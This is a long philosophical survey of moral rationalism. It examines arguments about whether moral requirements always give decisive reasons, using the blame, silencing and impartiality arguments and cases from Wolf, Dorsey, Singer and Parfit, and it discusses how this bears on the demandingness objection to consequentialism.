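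Smith now starts from what it is to be an agent. Classifying something as a parasite gives us a standard for ranking it, since the best parasites are those that live most successfully off their hosts. Smith thinks that we can rank agents in a similar way, and that moral requirements follow from what the best possible agent would be like. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he derives two principles that we have to balance. One resembles the principles of deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome, and the other resembles consequentialism. How much this morality demands will depend partly on the weight of the second principle. The harder task is to show that the standard for agents includes any concern for other people, since the standard for parasites doesn't include concern for their hosts.

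If no argument of this kind works, we can either stop defining moral requirements as requirements of reason or accept that there are no substantial moral truths. Zarpentine, in *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, uses psychological research on psychopaths to argue that moral requirements aren't in fact requirements of reason, and says this would give us grounds to do one or the other.

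The comparison with witches suggests the second option, since people who stopped believing in supernatural powers concluded that there were no witches. But we don't always respond to such discoveries this way. Mason (2023), in *Morality and Blame*, recounts Hilary Putnam's example in which we learn that all cats have always been robots built by Martians. Putnam thinks we would conclude that cats aren't animals, rather than that cats never existed. Moral requirements seem more like cats than witches. If you became convinced that a murderer without a conscience had no decisive reason to spare his victim, you would probably still think the murder was wrong.

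The definition also leaves open how demanding morality is. Smith says you may go to a play you have always wanted to see instead of helping a stranger with parcels, if your reason to help doesn't outweigh your reason to go. Under this definition, morality is moderate as long as people's own interests give them substantial reasons. But if a stranger's welfare always gives you as much reason to act as your own does, morality could demand nearly everything.

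### Blame and the thought "let me do the same"

A more widely discussed argument goes by way of blame. Allan Gibbard, Darwall, John Skorupski and Portmore have all defended versions of it:

1. If an act is morally wrong, anyone who does it without an excuse is blameworthy.
2. If someone would be blameworthy for doing an act without an excuse, they have decisive reason not to do it.
3. So if an act is morally wrong, there is decisive reason not to do it.

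The conclusion also applies to people who have an excuse. An excuse shows that someone wasn't fully responsible for what he did, not that there was any reason to do it.

Mason takes blame to consist of guilt, resentment and indignation. A person is blameworthy when these emotions fit what he did, as fear fits something dangerous, whether or not blaming him would do any good.

A consequentialist can reject the first premise. If "wrong" means only that the agent could have done something better, as Railton suggests, we have no reason to expect every wrong act to merit guilt. But then she can't use "wrong" to tell people what others may hold against them. Many utilitarians won't want to give up that use of the word. Mill, one of the founders of utilitarianism, explained wrongness in much the same way as the first premise does.

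Gibbard supports the second premise by pointing out that anger seems incoherent alongside the thought "If I am in his shoes let me do the same". Suppose you are furious with a colleague for leaving you to cover her shift while she went to a wedding. If you then realise that you would have gone too, and that going would have made perfect sense, it becomes hard to stay angry. Similarly, it is odd to feel guilty about something while hoping for another chance to do it.

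Mason finds two gaps in Gibbard's argument. Gibbard doesn't explain why the combination is incoherent, and even if it is, its incoherence may not settle whether the other person deserves blame. A man who cheats at cards and intends to keep cheating is in no position to resent another cheat, but the other cheat may still deserve resentment.

### Whether making amends requires a vow

To fill these gaps, Mason develops a better argument on Gibbard's behalf. Guilt typically moves people to make amends, and resentment and indignation move us to get wrongdoers to feel guilty and make amends. According to Mason's *Repudiation Principle*, making amends for an act requires committing yourself not to do it again in exactly the same circumstances. This would explain why guilt is incoherent if you are ready to do the same again, because guilt moves you towards a commitment you aren't prepared to make.

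If moral requirements always win, that would also help explain when guilt is fitting. Fear moves us to get away from things, which makes sense only if they are dangerous. Similarly, guilt moves us to renounce an act, which makes sense only if we had decisive reason not to do it. If we had sufficient reason to do it, it would make little sense to vow never to do it again.

Mason then argues that the Repudiation Principle is plausible only if we already accept moral rationalism. People can pay compensation without vowing not to repeat the offence. Gauguin could send his family money and still stand by his decision to leave. So if making amends requires such a vow, it must be because a full apology requires one. Some philosophers think that a full apology includes a promise not to repeat the offence, even under the same conditions.

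Mason tests this with a mother who hid her guilty son from the police, and an innocent man went to prison as a result. When the man is released, she tells him that she is sorry and that she wronged him. She would have done anything to prevent it except give up her son, and she would hide him again. If she had decisive reason to hand her son over, her apology is inadequate because she still doesn't see how much the wrong mattered. But if she had sufficient reason to hide him, she does see how much it mattered, and her apology is complete. So we can't judge the apology without knowing whether people can have sufficient reason to act wrongly.

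A defender of the principle might answer that the man can't trust someone who would let him go to prison again. But an apology can restore trust partially. The mother makes clear that he matters and that she takes moral standards very seriously. She doesn't show that she would always put those standards first, but whether a full apology must show this is again what's in dispute.

The defender might also say that we often apologise for acts that we would repeat and don't think wrong overall, such as missing a meeting to help at an accident. Perhaps the mother's apology sounds adequate only to people who half believe that she was permitted to hide her son. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't save the argument, because Mason claims only that the argument shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept its conclusion, and that seems right. He doesn't claim that the mother had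 sufficient reason to hide her son, or that moral rationalism is false.

### Whether it would be unjust to blame people who reasoned well

Portmore supports the second premise differently, by appealing to justice. In simplified form, he argues:

1. You can be blameworthy for an act only if you have the capacity to respond appropriately to the relevant reasons.
2. If you have sufficient reason to do something, then by using this capacity flawlessly you could be led to do it.
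3. It would be unjust to hold you responsible because you have this capacity and then blame you for doing what its flawless use could lead you to do.
4. Nobody is blameworthy if blaming them would be unjust.
5. So you aren't blameworthy for doing what you have sufficient reason to do.

Mason illustrates the idea with Tom, who can avoid a minor embarrassment only by telling Mary a small lie. Tom recognises that he has sufficient reason to lie and sufficient reason not to, and he lies. Blaming him seems unjust, because he made no mistake in his reasoning.

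This example isn't a good test, since many people will think Tom's lie was permissible. The argument works only if it is unjust to blame someone even when the act was wrong overall and he was fully responsible for it. Mason thinks it can be just to blame him in such a case. Wrongdoing often harms the victim, suggests that the victim doesn't matter, and makes it harder for people to trust one another. Somebody has to bear the burden of repairing this damage, and it is fairer for the wrongdoer to bear it than for the victim. Blame helps to ensure this by pushing him to apologise and pay compensation.

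This is a better argument that the wrongdoer should repair the damage than that he deserves to feel guilty. If you break a neighbour's window to reach a tap and put out a fire, you may owe her the price of the glass, but she shouldn't resent you. Mason could reply that breaking the window wasn't wrong. When someone has wronged us, we need a sincere apology as well as money, because he can't take back the suggestion that we don't matter just by paying.

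Other critics, including Dorsey, focus on the phrase "the relevant reasons". If it means only moral reasons, it is plausible that someone who can't respond to them isn't blameworthy, but the second step fails because responding to them flawlessly wouldn't lead anyone to do wrong. If it means all reasons, including those of self-interest, the second step is safe, but the first is harder to defend. Someone who was hopeless at looking after his own interests could still be to blame for cruelty if he understood perfectly well why he shouldn't be cruel. This seems a more serious problem for Portmore than the dispute about who should pay for repairs.

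Mason thinks the connection with blame does support a weaker claim, that we always have *strong* reasons not to act wrongly. To apologise sincerely, you have to acknowledge that you had strong reasons not to do what you did, such as the fact that it would hurt someone. The mother can acknowledge this and still think she had sufficient reason to hide her son.

Even this weaker claim causes trouble for consequentialism. If watching television would be slightly better than doing the ironing, and no other option would be better than television, consequentialism makes it wrong to iron. But you don't have a strong reason not to iron. The claim is much less of a problem for a requirement to make large sacrifices. When Sally needs a kidney to survive, Joe plainly has a strong reason to give her one, whether or not that reason is decisive.

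If the full argument succeeded, morality couldn't require Joe to give up his kidney when he had sufficient reason to keep it. But the argument doesn't establish how strong his reasons are, so it supports a moderate morality only if we add that people often have sufficient reason to put themselves or their families first.

### Whether duty silences inclination

If your promise to help a neighbour move house outweighs your reason to go to a concert, you should help her, but you still lose something you had reason to want. Some Kantians think that duty *silences* your wish to hear the concert rather than outweighing it. On their view, once you are morally required to keep the promise, the wish gives you no reason to break it.

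Crisp, in *Moral Rationalism and Demandingness in Kant*, finds a restricted version of this idea in Marcel van Ackeren and Martin Sticker's interpretation of Kant. On this interpretation, you may have reasons to follow your inclinations until they conflict with duty, but when they do, you don't weigh those reasons against duty.

Hurley's account of Kant helps to explain why someone might believe this. David Brink, whom he discusses, distinguishes two kinds of practical demand in Kant. *Categorical imperatives* apply to you simply because you can deliberate and act on reasons. *Hypothetical imperatives* depend on your interests and desires, but only on those that the moral law hasn't ruled out. This gives us an argument for moral rationalism:

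1. What you want gives you a reason to act only if the moral law permits you to pursue it in that way.
2. If you are morally required to do something, the moral law doesn't permit you to pursue anything that conflicts with it.
3. So if you are morally required to do something, nothing you want gives you a reason not to do it.

The argument relies on the first premise, which is convincing in some cases. A good judge who is offered £10,000 to convict an innocent man doesn't regard the money as even an insufficient reason to accept, and doubling the offer doesn't bring her any closer to having one.

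Other cases fit less well. York's village guard must blow her horn even though this will draw the attackers towards her. Her wish to stay alive still seems to be a very good reason not to blow it, which is partly why we admire her when she does. A Kantian can answer that her life matters and that she loses something terrible, but that this loss can't justify betraying the people who rely on her. If this means only that her reason isn't good enough, however, the answer is hard to distinguish from the view that duty outweighs her reason. To show that duty silences her reason, the Kantian has to explain why such a loss doesn't count against blowing the horn at all.

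Silencing becomes much less plausible if duty is very demanding. Suppose Juan is required to pay for a well instead of visiting his wife. Silencing implies that her unhappiness gives him no reason to go, which is harder to accept than the claim that the villagers' thirst outweighs it. If nearly every choice were subject to a requirement like this one, the people and activities we love would hardly ever give us reasons of their own.

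Kantians can avoid this result because they don't think we have a duty to do as much good as possible. Kant distinguishes *perfect duties*, such as the duty not to make lying promises, from *imperfect duties*, such as the duty to help others. An imperfect duty requires you to adopt an aim but leaves you some latitude in how to pursue it. You must make other people's happiness one of your aims, but you don't have to spend this particular evening at the food bank.

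According to Hurley, Darwall points out that Kant holds that we have moral reasons to donate to the poor but doesn't say that they always outweigh our reasons for not giving. When they don't, we aren't required to give, so no duty silences our reasons to keep the money. Silencing is therefore different from strong overridingness, under which even the weakest moral reason would defeat those reasons.

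How much this latitude softens the duty to help depends on what it covers. If you may choose whom to help and when, but not how much to do, the duty could still take up your whole life. Many Kantians look for latitude over how much to do in the rest of Kant's system of duties, which includes duties to ourselves, special obligations to particular people, and an indirect duty to secure our own happiness. These duties might limit how much we must do for strangers. Sticker and van Ackeren (2018) examine this argument critically in *The Demandingness of Beneficence and Kant's System of Duties*.

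The indirect duty to secure our own happiness looks like a weak limit. Kant's reason for it is that unhappy people are more tempted to neglect their duties, which resembles the consequentialist's reply that Affluent may take a holiday because she would otherwise burn out and give less. The indirect duty protects only as much happiness as she needs to keep doing her duty. If she would be just as dutiful without the music lessons, it doesn't justify them. Duties to oneself might protect more, but Williams would object that someone who watches a film for pleasure shouldn't have to call this a duty.

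The latitude also applies only to imperfect duties. If Joe could save his own life only by killing Sally, Kant's theory would require him to die, and his wish to live would give him no reason to kill her. A Kantian morality can therefore require fairly little help for others and still require people to die when they could survive only by breaking a perfect duty. We can conclude from the argument from silencing only that a duty wins once we have one, not where perfect duties end and imperfect ones begin.

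### The impartial standpoint as the standpoint of reason

Singer's later work with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek is the best support here for a very demanding morality. Hurley reports that in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer drop Singer's earlier view that reasons depend on desires, and argue that the moral point of view, which they understand as that of an impartial spectator, is the rational point of view. Hurley notes that this makes moral rationalism trivially true, because any act required from the impartial point of view is then also required by reason.

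On this view, consequentialists can keep both their theory and moral rationalism. Affluent is morally required to give her money to the aid agency and has decisive reason to do so. If she buys the music lessons because she loves her children, she makes a mistake about what to do, even if an understandable one.

This goes further than Sidgwick did. He thought it was reasonable to promote everyone's good but also reasonable to pursue your own, and he couldn't find an argument that would make a rational egoist give up egoism. To rule out the second option, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need to show that Joe has no reason to give his own losses any extra weight. Joe loses 10 units of well-being if he gives Sally a kidney, and she loses 50 if he doesn't. Nearly everyone accepts that he has some reason to save her. But if he also has reason to care about his own losses six times as much as hers, his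 loss counts as 60 and he has sufficient reason to refuse.

They also need a particular account of impartiality. Brink interprets Kant as holding that the standpoint of reason is impartial, and Barbara Herman interprets him similarly. But the Kantian asks which aims people may pursue consistently with principles that apply to everyone, rather than telling each person to maximise total welfare. Joe's aim of keeping his kidney may be one such aim. Hurley also discusses Adam Smith, whose reasonable person takes the point of view of an impartial spectator and guards against self-love by developing rules of justice and beneficence. These rules needn't require people to do as much good as possible either.

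Someone can agree that reason is impartial and still reject the demanding conclusion, because a rule that allows every parent to give some priority to their own children favours no particular parent or child. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that the rule still lets Affluent ignore a greater need elsewhere, and that an impartial spectator would care more about that need. This is true of a spectator who cares only about how much good people do. But another impartial spectator might also care about whether parents can devote themselves to their own children, and approve of that devotion even when the money would do more good elsewhere. To show that Affluent has decisive reason to give up the lessons, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to explain why the second spectator is less rational than the first.

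## Arguments that morality is one weight among many

Philosophers who treat morality as one weight among many have offered both cases in which someone has sufficient reason to do wrong and accounts of what else in life could compete with morality. A reason to reject moral rationalism requires at least one of these, since finding every argument for it unconvincing is not enough.

### Wolf's moral saints

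*Moral Saints* (Wolf 1982) describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person's life would have to revolve around improving other people's welfare. Wolf imagines two such people. The Loving Saint finds all his happiness in making others happy. The Rational Saint wants what the rest of us want, but gives it up out of duty.

Both saints would miss a great deal, because time spent raising money for Oxfam can't be spent reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving one's backhand. Some good qualities conflict with saintliness more directly. A sarcastic wit needs some resignation about people's faults, but a saint has to keep looking for the best in them. A saint also couldn't justify making an elaborate duck pâté when the same work could feed the hungry. Wolf worries that a saint would end up dull-witted, humourless or bland.

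Any single-minded life may be narrow, but Wolf thinks that a desire to be as moral as possible affects other desires differently. A devoted pianist gives up fishing because she loves the piano more. The saint has to treat morality as a higher kind of concern, one that fishing can't compete with. If the Loving Saint gladly gives up his fishing trip whenever morality requires it, we may wonder whether he really loved fishing. The Rational Saint does love it, but never lets himself fully enjoy it, which looks like self-hatred.

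Utilitarians can point out that interesting, well-rounded people make themselves and others happy. Wolf answers that this gain is tiny compared with the good they could do for the sick and starving. A utilitarian might still allow himself a few carefully monitored hobbies, such as growing roses. But he would value the roses as a contribution to general happiness and would have to give them up for anything that contributed more, while someone who loves roses for their beauty might refuse the exchange.

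Adams (1984), in *Saints*, suggests that utilitarians have more options than this. If some people do the most good by pursuing their own happiness, a utilitarian can call them as morally worthy as anyone could be. That is true, but if Wolf is right about how much good we could do for the starving, few well-off people are in this position.

Wolf doesn't conclude that utilitarians or Kantians are mistaken about morality. She thinks Mother Teresa was obviously morally better than Katharine Hepburn, but that choosing Hepburn as a role model is just as rational and good. Besides the moral point of view, Wolf describes what she calls the point of view of individual perfection, from which we ask what kinds of people it would be good to be. This differs from self-interest, since the Loving Saint may be perfectly happy and we might still be sorry if our children turned out like him. From each point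 of view, the other has only limited value. Wolf therefore rejects the assumption that "it is always better to be morally better".

This doesn't show that anyone has sufficient reason to do *wrong*. Ordinary morality doesn't require people to be saints, and Wolf thinks that any plausible moral theory must allow for supererogatory acts. A moral rationalist can therefore agree that the oboist has good reason to practise, and add that practising is permissible. The argument threatens moral rationalism only if we combine it with a theory such as consequentialism, which requires us always to do what is best. If the oboist could do more good at Oxfam, either she does wrong with sufficient reason or consequentialism is false.

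### The mother who hides her son

The mother in Mason's test of apologies comes from a later essay by Wolf. She hides her guilty son from the police and lets an innocent man go to prison in his place. Her son would suffer greatly if he were caught. Hiding him seems wrong, yet many people would hesitate to say that she makes a mistake.

This case is harder for moral rationalists than Affluent's. They can easily say that morality permits Affluent to buy her children music lessons, but they can much less plausibly say that it permits a mother to let a stranger serve her son's sentence. Unlike Gauguin's case, this one doesn't depend on how things turn out, and nobody else gains anything that might make us glad of her choice.

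A rationalist could say that the mother has an excuse but no justification, because love like hers makes it almost impossible to hand over a child. When we say we would have done the same, we may only be admitting to the same weakness. But many of us would still sympathise if she hid him after thinking it over calmly for a week, rather than in a panic.

Her reasons may be moral too, since parents have special obligations to their children, in which case the conflict lies within morality. But those obligations would have to be very extensive to include helping a child escape punishment when doing so harms an innocent man. If they aren't that extensive, her reason to go against her duty is her love for her child.

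Our reactions also change with the stakes, which suggests that we are weighing something. Suppose the son would have to pay a £200 fine, while the innocent man would spend ten years in prison. Hardly anyone would think the mother had sufficient reason to hide her son. Now suppose the son faces execution and the innocent man faces the fine. Hiding her son may not even be wrong. It seems wrong but perhaps justified only when the stakes lie between these extremes. People who share that reaction have some evidence against moral rationalism. Those who don't will say that the act becomes permissible at the same point as it becomes justified.

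### Dorsey's less dramatic wrongs

Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, looks for counterexamples in less extreme cases. He distinguishes the claim that we always have *some* reason to do what morality requires from the claim that we always have *sufficient* reason to do it. He can accept both and still reject moral rationalism. His main cases are these:

- Sarah has promised a friend that, as a political protest, she will speak first when she meets the Queen of England and say "Hey there, Queensie!" Keeping the promise would also produce slightly more happiness than breaking it. When the moment comes, she follows protocol.
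- Fred Astaire put five weeks of "backbreaking physical work" into a dance for the 1946 film *Blue Skies*. Suppose he neglected his family, or people in need, to do it.
- Andrea's younger sibling has died, and her parents are devastated. She could go to the local university, live at home and comfort them, with little effort and no real harm to her prospects. She chooses a college halfway across the country because going there matters to her.

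Dorsey finds it plausible that Sarah and Andrea act wrongly, and very plausible that all three are justified. He adds that we can be confident they are justified before we know whether they acted wrongly. If moral rationalism were true, we would have to know first whether they acted wrongly, because a wrong act couldn't be justified.

But Dorsey does exclude "truly awful" possibilities, such as Astaire breaking a rival dancer's ankles. Excluding them requires at least a rough moral judgment, and a rationalist can say that this judgment is why we are confident. You can be sure that a footbridge will hold you without knowing exactly how much weight it can bear, but its strength still matters. Similarly, we may be sure that Astaire was justified because we are fairly sure that five weeks of hard rehearsal did nobody a serious wrong.

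Dorsey replies that an act can be morally impermissible without being terrible. That is true, but to refute moral rationalism he needs a case in which we are confident that the act is both wrong and justified. Andrea's case comes closest, because her parents need her so much and she would give up little by staying. Yet these details also make it less clear that she has sufficient reason to leave.

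Some philosophers think looking for such a case is hopeless. The blog post *Are there non-moral reasons?* (2008) argues that the moral point of view takes everything into consideration, so any real reason counts morally. On this view, it is incoherent to say that you morally ought to do something but, all things considered, shouldn't. One commenter objected that this assumes the point in dispute.

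Dorsey allows that rationalists might establish something similar. To do so, they would have to work out what morality requires without assuming that its requirements are always decisive, work out separately what people have reason to do, and then show that the two never conflict. They would need to explain, for example, why royal protocol or the beauty of a dance can make it morally permissible to break a promise. Dorsey doubts that they can do this, though he admits he can't prove it impossible.

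### Singer's hiker and Carlsmith's mountain

As Hurley notes, Singer long thought his argument about famine showed only what people *morally* ought to give. To show that they also had decisive reason to give it, he would have needed a link between reason and ethics, and in *Practical Ethics* he held that all attempts to find one had failed.

Singer still wrote in this way in 2009, when he described a woman called Helen. She accepts that, while others are in such need, she is morally justified in keeping only enough money to meet her basic needs. But she badly wants to go hiking in the mountains, which means paying for travel, accommodation and equipment. She doesn't think her desire morally justifies the expense, but she doesn't think going would be irrational either. *The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* cites Helen as an example of how someone can accept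 a very demanding morality without always obeying it.

Singer's view that we can use reason only to work out how to get what we want awkwardly implies that a man who cares about nobody else may have no reason to pull the child out of the pond. Dorsey avoids this by assuming that some reasons don't depend on our desires. So people can treat morality as one weight among many without accepting the theory of reasons that Singer later gave up.

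Joe Carlsmith's essay *Care and demandingness* questions the way people often treat the large sacrifices a moral claim would require as evidence against it. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning sounds strange elsewhere. Having to drive three hours back is no evidence that you didn't take a wrong turn. If your true love is waiting at the top of a mountain, the exhausting climb is no evidence that true love isn't so great.

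Carlsmith accepts that morality might have a limit if it is a set of rules for living together, like a tax that people would refuse to pay if it were too high. But the more we see helping others as one of the things we care about, the less reason we have to expect it to demand little of us. It may require large sacrifices and still be worth them. To judge whether it is, Carlsmith recommends imagining both sides as vividly and accurately as possible. Helen would then think about the people her money could help and about the mountains, and ask which she cares about more, instead of whether she has done as much as morality requires.

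The comparison works better for values than for requirements. The height of the mountain doesn't affect how lovable the person at the top is, but it does affect whether you should make the climb. In the same way, a stranger's life is worth just as much when saving it takes a large sacrifice, but the size of the sacrifice may still affect whether you are required to make it. Critics who press the demandingness objection are usually making this point about requirements. Carlsmith asks whether helping is worth it, and the answer depends partly on the sacrifice. But this approach doesn't give someone who cares very little about strangers, even on reflection, much reason to help them.

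### How the weighing could work

If moral reasons don't always override other reasons, we need some idea of how the two compare. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick accepted both the general good and one's own good as rational aims but found no further principle to decide between them, a view known as the *dualism of practical reason*. The two aims would always coincide if God rewarded people for doing right, but Sidgwick couldn't establish that God does.

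It seems plausible that Joe could rationally either give Sally a kidney or keep it. But on Sidgwick's view, when morality and self-interest conflict, either choice is rational no matter how much is lost on the other side. If Joe could save a million lives by putting up with a headache, he would still have sufficient reason to refuse. That is hard to believe, and it isn't really weighing the two kinds of reason against each other.

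Derek Parfit proposed a less extreme view, on which we can compare the two, but only imprecisely. Suppose a loss to Joe gives him between one and ten times as much reason to act as the same loss to a stranger, and no exact figure is correct. If losing a kidney would reduce his well-being by 10 units, his reason to keep it has a weight between 10 and 100.

| If Joe keeps the kidney, others lose | What he has reason to do |
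|---|---|
| 5 | Decisive reason to keep it |
| 50 | Sufficient reason to keep it or give it |
| 51 | Sufficient reason to keep it or give it |
| 1,000 | Decisive reason to give it |

If the reasons were exactly equal when Sally stood to lose 50, one more unit would make one side stronger, but if the comparison is imprecise, one more unit makes no difference. People often think about large sacrifices this way. They don't believe the reasons on each side are exactly equal, but they also don't think a slightly larger benefit would settle the matter.

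This conclusion depends on the range, though. If Joe's losses counted at most twice as much as Sally's, his reason to keep the kidney would weigh no more than 20, and he would have decisive reason to save her. A consequentialist who thinks reason is impartial will say that his losses should count exactly as much as hers. We can't choose between these figures just by noting that comparisons are imprecise.

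Copp doubts that there is any scale for such comparisons. If somebody claims that we can rank morality against self-interest from a standpoint called "reason", which has final authority, Copp would ask what standard gives it that authority. If reason ranks first only by its own standard, that doesn't set it apart, because morality and self-interest could each rank first by their own standards too. If reason ranks first by some further standard, then that standard has final authority, and we can ask the same question about it. So perhaps Andrea morally ought to stay with her parents and, for her own sake, ought to leave, and there is no further answer about what she ought to do overall.

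This would refute moral rationalism, but it wouldn't help Dorsey, who thinks that Andrea is justified *overall*. If no standpoint ranks morality against self-interest, neither her interests nor her moral reasons can outweigh the other. Copp's argument also assumes that we can compare two reasons only if some standpoint has the authority to rank them. But the teacher with the cracked tooth can see that his pain matters more than the meeting, even if he can't say what gives any standpoint the authority to rank them.

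Wolf takes roughly this position. She doubts that any theory could tell us when to be moral and how moral to be, because such a theory would face the same objections as a moral theory that tried to govern the whole of life. At some point, she says, we have to ask how to live, without committing ourselves in advance to any one system of values. She calls this a healthy form of intuitionism. Its disadvantage is that if Joe and Sally each think carefully about the kidney and reach different conclusions, neither can show the other where they went wrong.

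### The finite-weight problem

Another of Dorsey's cases suggests a serious difficulty. Derek has one day to live and has always wanted to see Las Vegas. His neighbour Gil has just withdrawn thousands of dollars as a wedding present for his son. When Gil refuses to hand over the money, Derek beats him up, takes it and flies to Las Vegas. Dorsey uses the case to argue that doing wrong can be in someone's interest. He adds that even if wrongdoing is bad for Derek in itself, benefits such as saying goodbye to a long-lost relative could make up for it.

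But if morality is one weight among many, these benefits might also outweigh the *moral* reasons against the robbery. Suppose those reasons weigh 200 and Derek's reason to see Las Vegas weighs 50. He then has decisive reason to leave Gil alone. If the goodbye adds 80 and achieving another lifelong goal while he is there adds another 80, his reasons for the robbery total 210, and he seems to have decisive reason to beat up his neighbour.

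The same thing could happen with any wrong, however serious:

1. The moral reasons against a wrong have some finite weight.
2. Reasons of self-interest can add up to any weight, if the gain is large enough.
3. We can compare the two on a single scale.
4. So for every wrong, there is some private gain that would give a person decisive reason to commit it.

For example, if the moral reasons against a murder weigh 10,000 and each extra year of healthy life weighs 10, then someone who would gain 1,001 years from the murder has decisive reason to kill. Making the comparison imprecise only changes how many years are needed.

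#### Accepting the conclusion

The simplest answer is to accept this. Nobody can gain a thousand years of life by killing someone, and our intuitions about such an unrealistic case may not be reliable. In realistic cases, a large finite weight gives the right answer. If Portmore's Anita murdered her uncle for his heart, she might gain forty years, which would weigh only 400. But this answer implies that she is right to spare him only because she would gain too little by killing him. Many people think that she shouldn't consider what she would gain at all.

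#### Giving grave wrongs unlimited weight

We could instead say that no private gain, however large, can outweigh a murder, while smaller wrongs such as Sarah's broken promise have finite weight. But this view has trouble with risk. Suppose that driving to a concert carries a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian. If the reason not to kill has infinite weight, then even a tiny chance of killing has infinite weight, so the concert could never justify the drive.

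If we ignored any risk smaller than one in a million, you could drive to a concert whenever you liked. But driving to all eleven concerts on a season ticket would carry a total risk of slightly more than one in a million, so you could never have sufficient reason to use the ticket. A defender could limit the infinite weight to *intentional* killing, which would permit the drives, but would then have to explain why a wrong just short of that, such as deliberately crippling someone, has only finite weight.

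#### Limiting what private gains can weigh

A third answer is that each further private gain matters less than the last. If the first extra century of life weighs 1,000, the next 500, the next 250 and so on, the total never reaches 2,000. No number of extra years could then justify a murder that weighs 10,000, but a large enough gain could still outweigh a robbery that weighs 200.

This gives most of the results that people want, but it also has the strange implication that you would have almost no more reason to want a million years of happiness than a thousand. If the same limit applies to strangers' gains, a stranger's interest in a very long life stops growing too. If it doesn't, we need to know why the limit applies only to the agent's own gains.

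#### Disqualifying what people gain by wrongdoing

Finally, we could deny that a gain counts if someone gets it by doing a grave wrong, as with the good judge and the bribe. Anita's forty years would then weigh nothing against murder, though they would weigh a great deal in favour of an ordinary transplant. But if *every* wrong disqualifies what people gain by it, nobody can justify a wrong by what they gain from it, and we are close to moral rationalism again. If only grave wrongs do, we have to say which wrongs are grave. Defenders of Wolf's mother will want to count her son's freedom in favour of hiding him, even though she secures it by letting an innocent man go to prison.

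#### Whether moral rationalists can avoid the problem

Moral rationalists who weigh reasons face the same difficulty. According to de Kenessey's *The Relation between Moral Reasons and Moral Requirement*, an act is morally required if and only if the moral reasons for it are strong enough by themselves to outweigh all the reasons, moral and non-moral, for any alternative. Given the figures above, when the murderer stands to gain 1,001 years, the moral reasons to spare the victim no longer outweigh the reasons to kill, so sparing him isn't even morally required. This conclusion is worse than saying that the murder is wrong but justified. Rationalists can avoid it by adopting one of the last three answers, but their opponents can adopt the same answers, with the same drawbacks.

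### What becomes of the demandingness objection

If morality is one weight among many, a consequentialist can tell Affluent that she morally ought to give her money to the aid agency but may still have sufficient reason to buy the music lessons. *The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* recommends this response to anyone who accepts a demanding theory. We can keep morality's demands and accept that people don't always have decisive reason to obey them, rather than weaken the demands until they do. We should then expect decent people to fall short of those demands, because morality isn't the only thing that guides them.

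This gives the consequentialist a reply to the demandingness objection. She can agree with critics that Affluent may reasonably keep her money but reject their inference that morality permits it.

#### Whether such a morality really demands anything

Dorsey reports that Hurley challenged defences of this kind in a 2006 paper, "Does Consequentialism Make Too Many Demands, or None at All?" Hurley says that if moral standards have no special connection with our reasons for acting, morality moves "toward the margins of meaningful inquiry" into what we have good reason to do. The rules of a game could require players to hop on one leg until they collapsed, but this would hardly be a burden if anyone could stop playing. Similarly, if people have good reason to ignore consequentialism's requirements, it is unclear in what sense the theory demands anything of them.

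Joe Horton, quoted in *The Division of Normativity*, describes morality as one department of practical reason. He asks what could give that department the right to order Affluent not to buy the lessons if we have taken account of every department and concluded that she should. *The Division of Normativity* answers that moral authority comes from morality, as legal authority comes from law. But people can accept that the law requires something and still ask whether to obey it, so this answer doesn't explain why a moral order should matter to Affluent.

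Dorsey's better reply is that denying moral rationalism doesn't make morality marginal. He can still say that moral requirements are usually decisive and that people always have sufficient reason to follow them, so someone who always put morality first would never act unreasonably. Hurley reads Wolf as holding a similar view, on which everyone must take moral reasons into account and these reasons are sometimes decisive.

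But a consequentialist can't give this reply as easily, because her theory makes almost every evening at home wrong. If people usually have sufficient reason to stay in, the theory's requirements usually aren't decisive. Nor is it clear that we always have sufficient reason to obey them. You might not be justified, for example, in saving a stranger instead of your partner for the sake of one extra second of mild pleasure. Hurley's retort is therefore most damaging to consequentialism, the theory this defence was meant to help.

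Still, "none at all" is an exaggeration. If you stay in when you could be delivering food parcels, the fact that people will go hungry is a strong reason to get up, whether or not it is decisive. The further verdict that staying in is *wrong* loses its importance, because consequentialists have to say the same of nearly everything else you might do that evening.

#### Scheffler's alternative

If morality is moderate and pervasive, as Scheffler prefers to think, Affluent may do nothing wrong by buying the lessons, and we don't need to decide whether she has sufficient reason to defy morality. Scheffler suspects that people who give examples like Andrea's assume that morality is strict. Dorsey replies that even if morality does let Andrea leave home, that permission seems irrelevant, because she is justified by how much leaving matters to her.

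Dorsey also admits that a rationalist can redescribe any supposed case of justified wrongdoing as one in which the act was permissible. The two sides needn't disagree about what Andrea should do. In his view, their disagreement is about what morality requires, and we have to settle it by asking which account of morality is more plausible.

By this standard, Scheffler's description fits Affluent better than it fits the mother. It doesn't sound strange to say that a woman who already gives a good deal to charity may pay for her children's music lessons, but it does to tell the man in prison that the mother was morally permitted to leave him there. A moderate morality can reduce the number of cases in which people seem to have sufficient reason to do wrong, but it may not remove all of them.

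#### Whether the view makes excuses easy

Suppose a man cheats on his expenses to pay for a better holiday. He agrees that it is wrong, but says he weighed the wrong against the holiday and found he had sufficient reason to do it. If morality is only one weight among many, anyone could say the same.

*The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* answers this with the example of Kenny, who values things he can get only by harming others and who reasons flawlessly about how to get them. Kenny isn't irrational, but he is still morally to blame. He would need a moral excuse to escape moral blame, and wanting something very much isn't one. So the man with the expenses remains morally blameworthy, whatever other reasons he had. The paper thus rejects the premise, used in the argument from blame, that nobody is blameworthy for doing what they have sufficient reason to do.

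The worry is that if he thinks he did what he had most reason to do, he may take moral blame no more seriously than a complaint about how he holds his fork. If reasons depend on his desires, as Singer once thought, he may be entitled to dismiss the blame, provided he wants the holiday enough. If they don't, he can be mistaken about what the holiday justifies, and other people can tell him that it was never a good enough reason to cheat.

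He is also a biased judge, because he gets the holiday. Someone who knows this about herself might resolve to obey moral requirements in all but the most extreme cases, even though she believes they can be outweighed. If morality is moderate, this policy protects her from her own excuses and leaves most of her life unchanged. But if consequentialism is true, it would require her to give up almost everything she hoped other reasons would let her keep.

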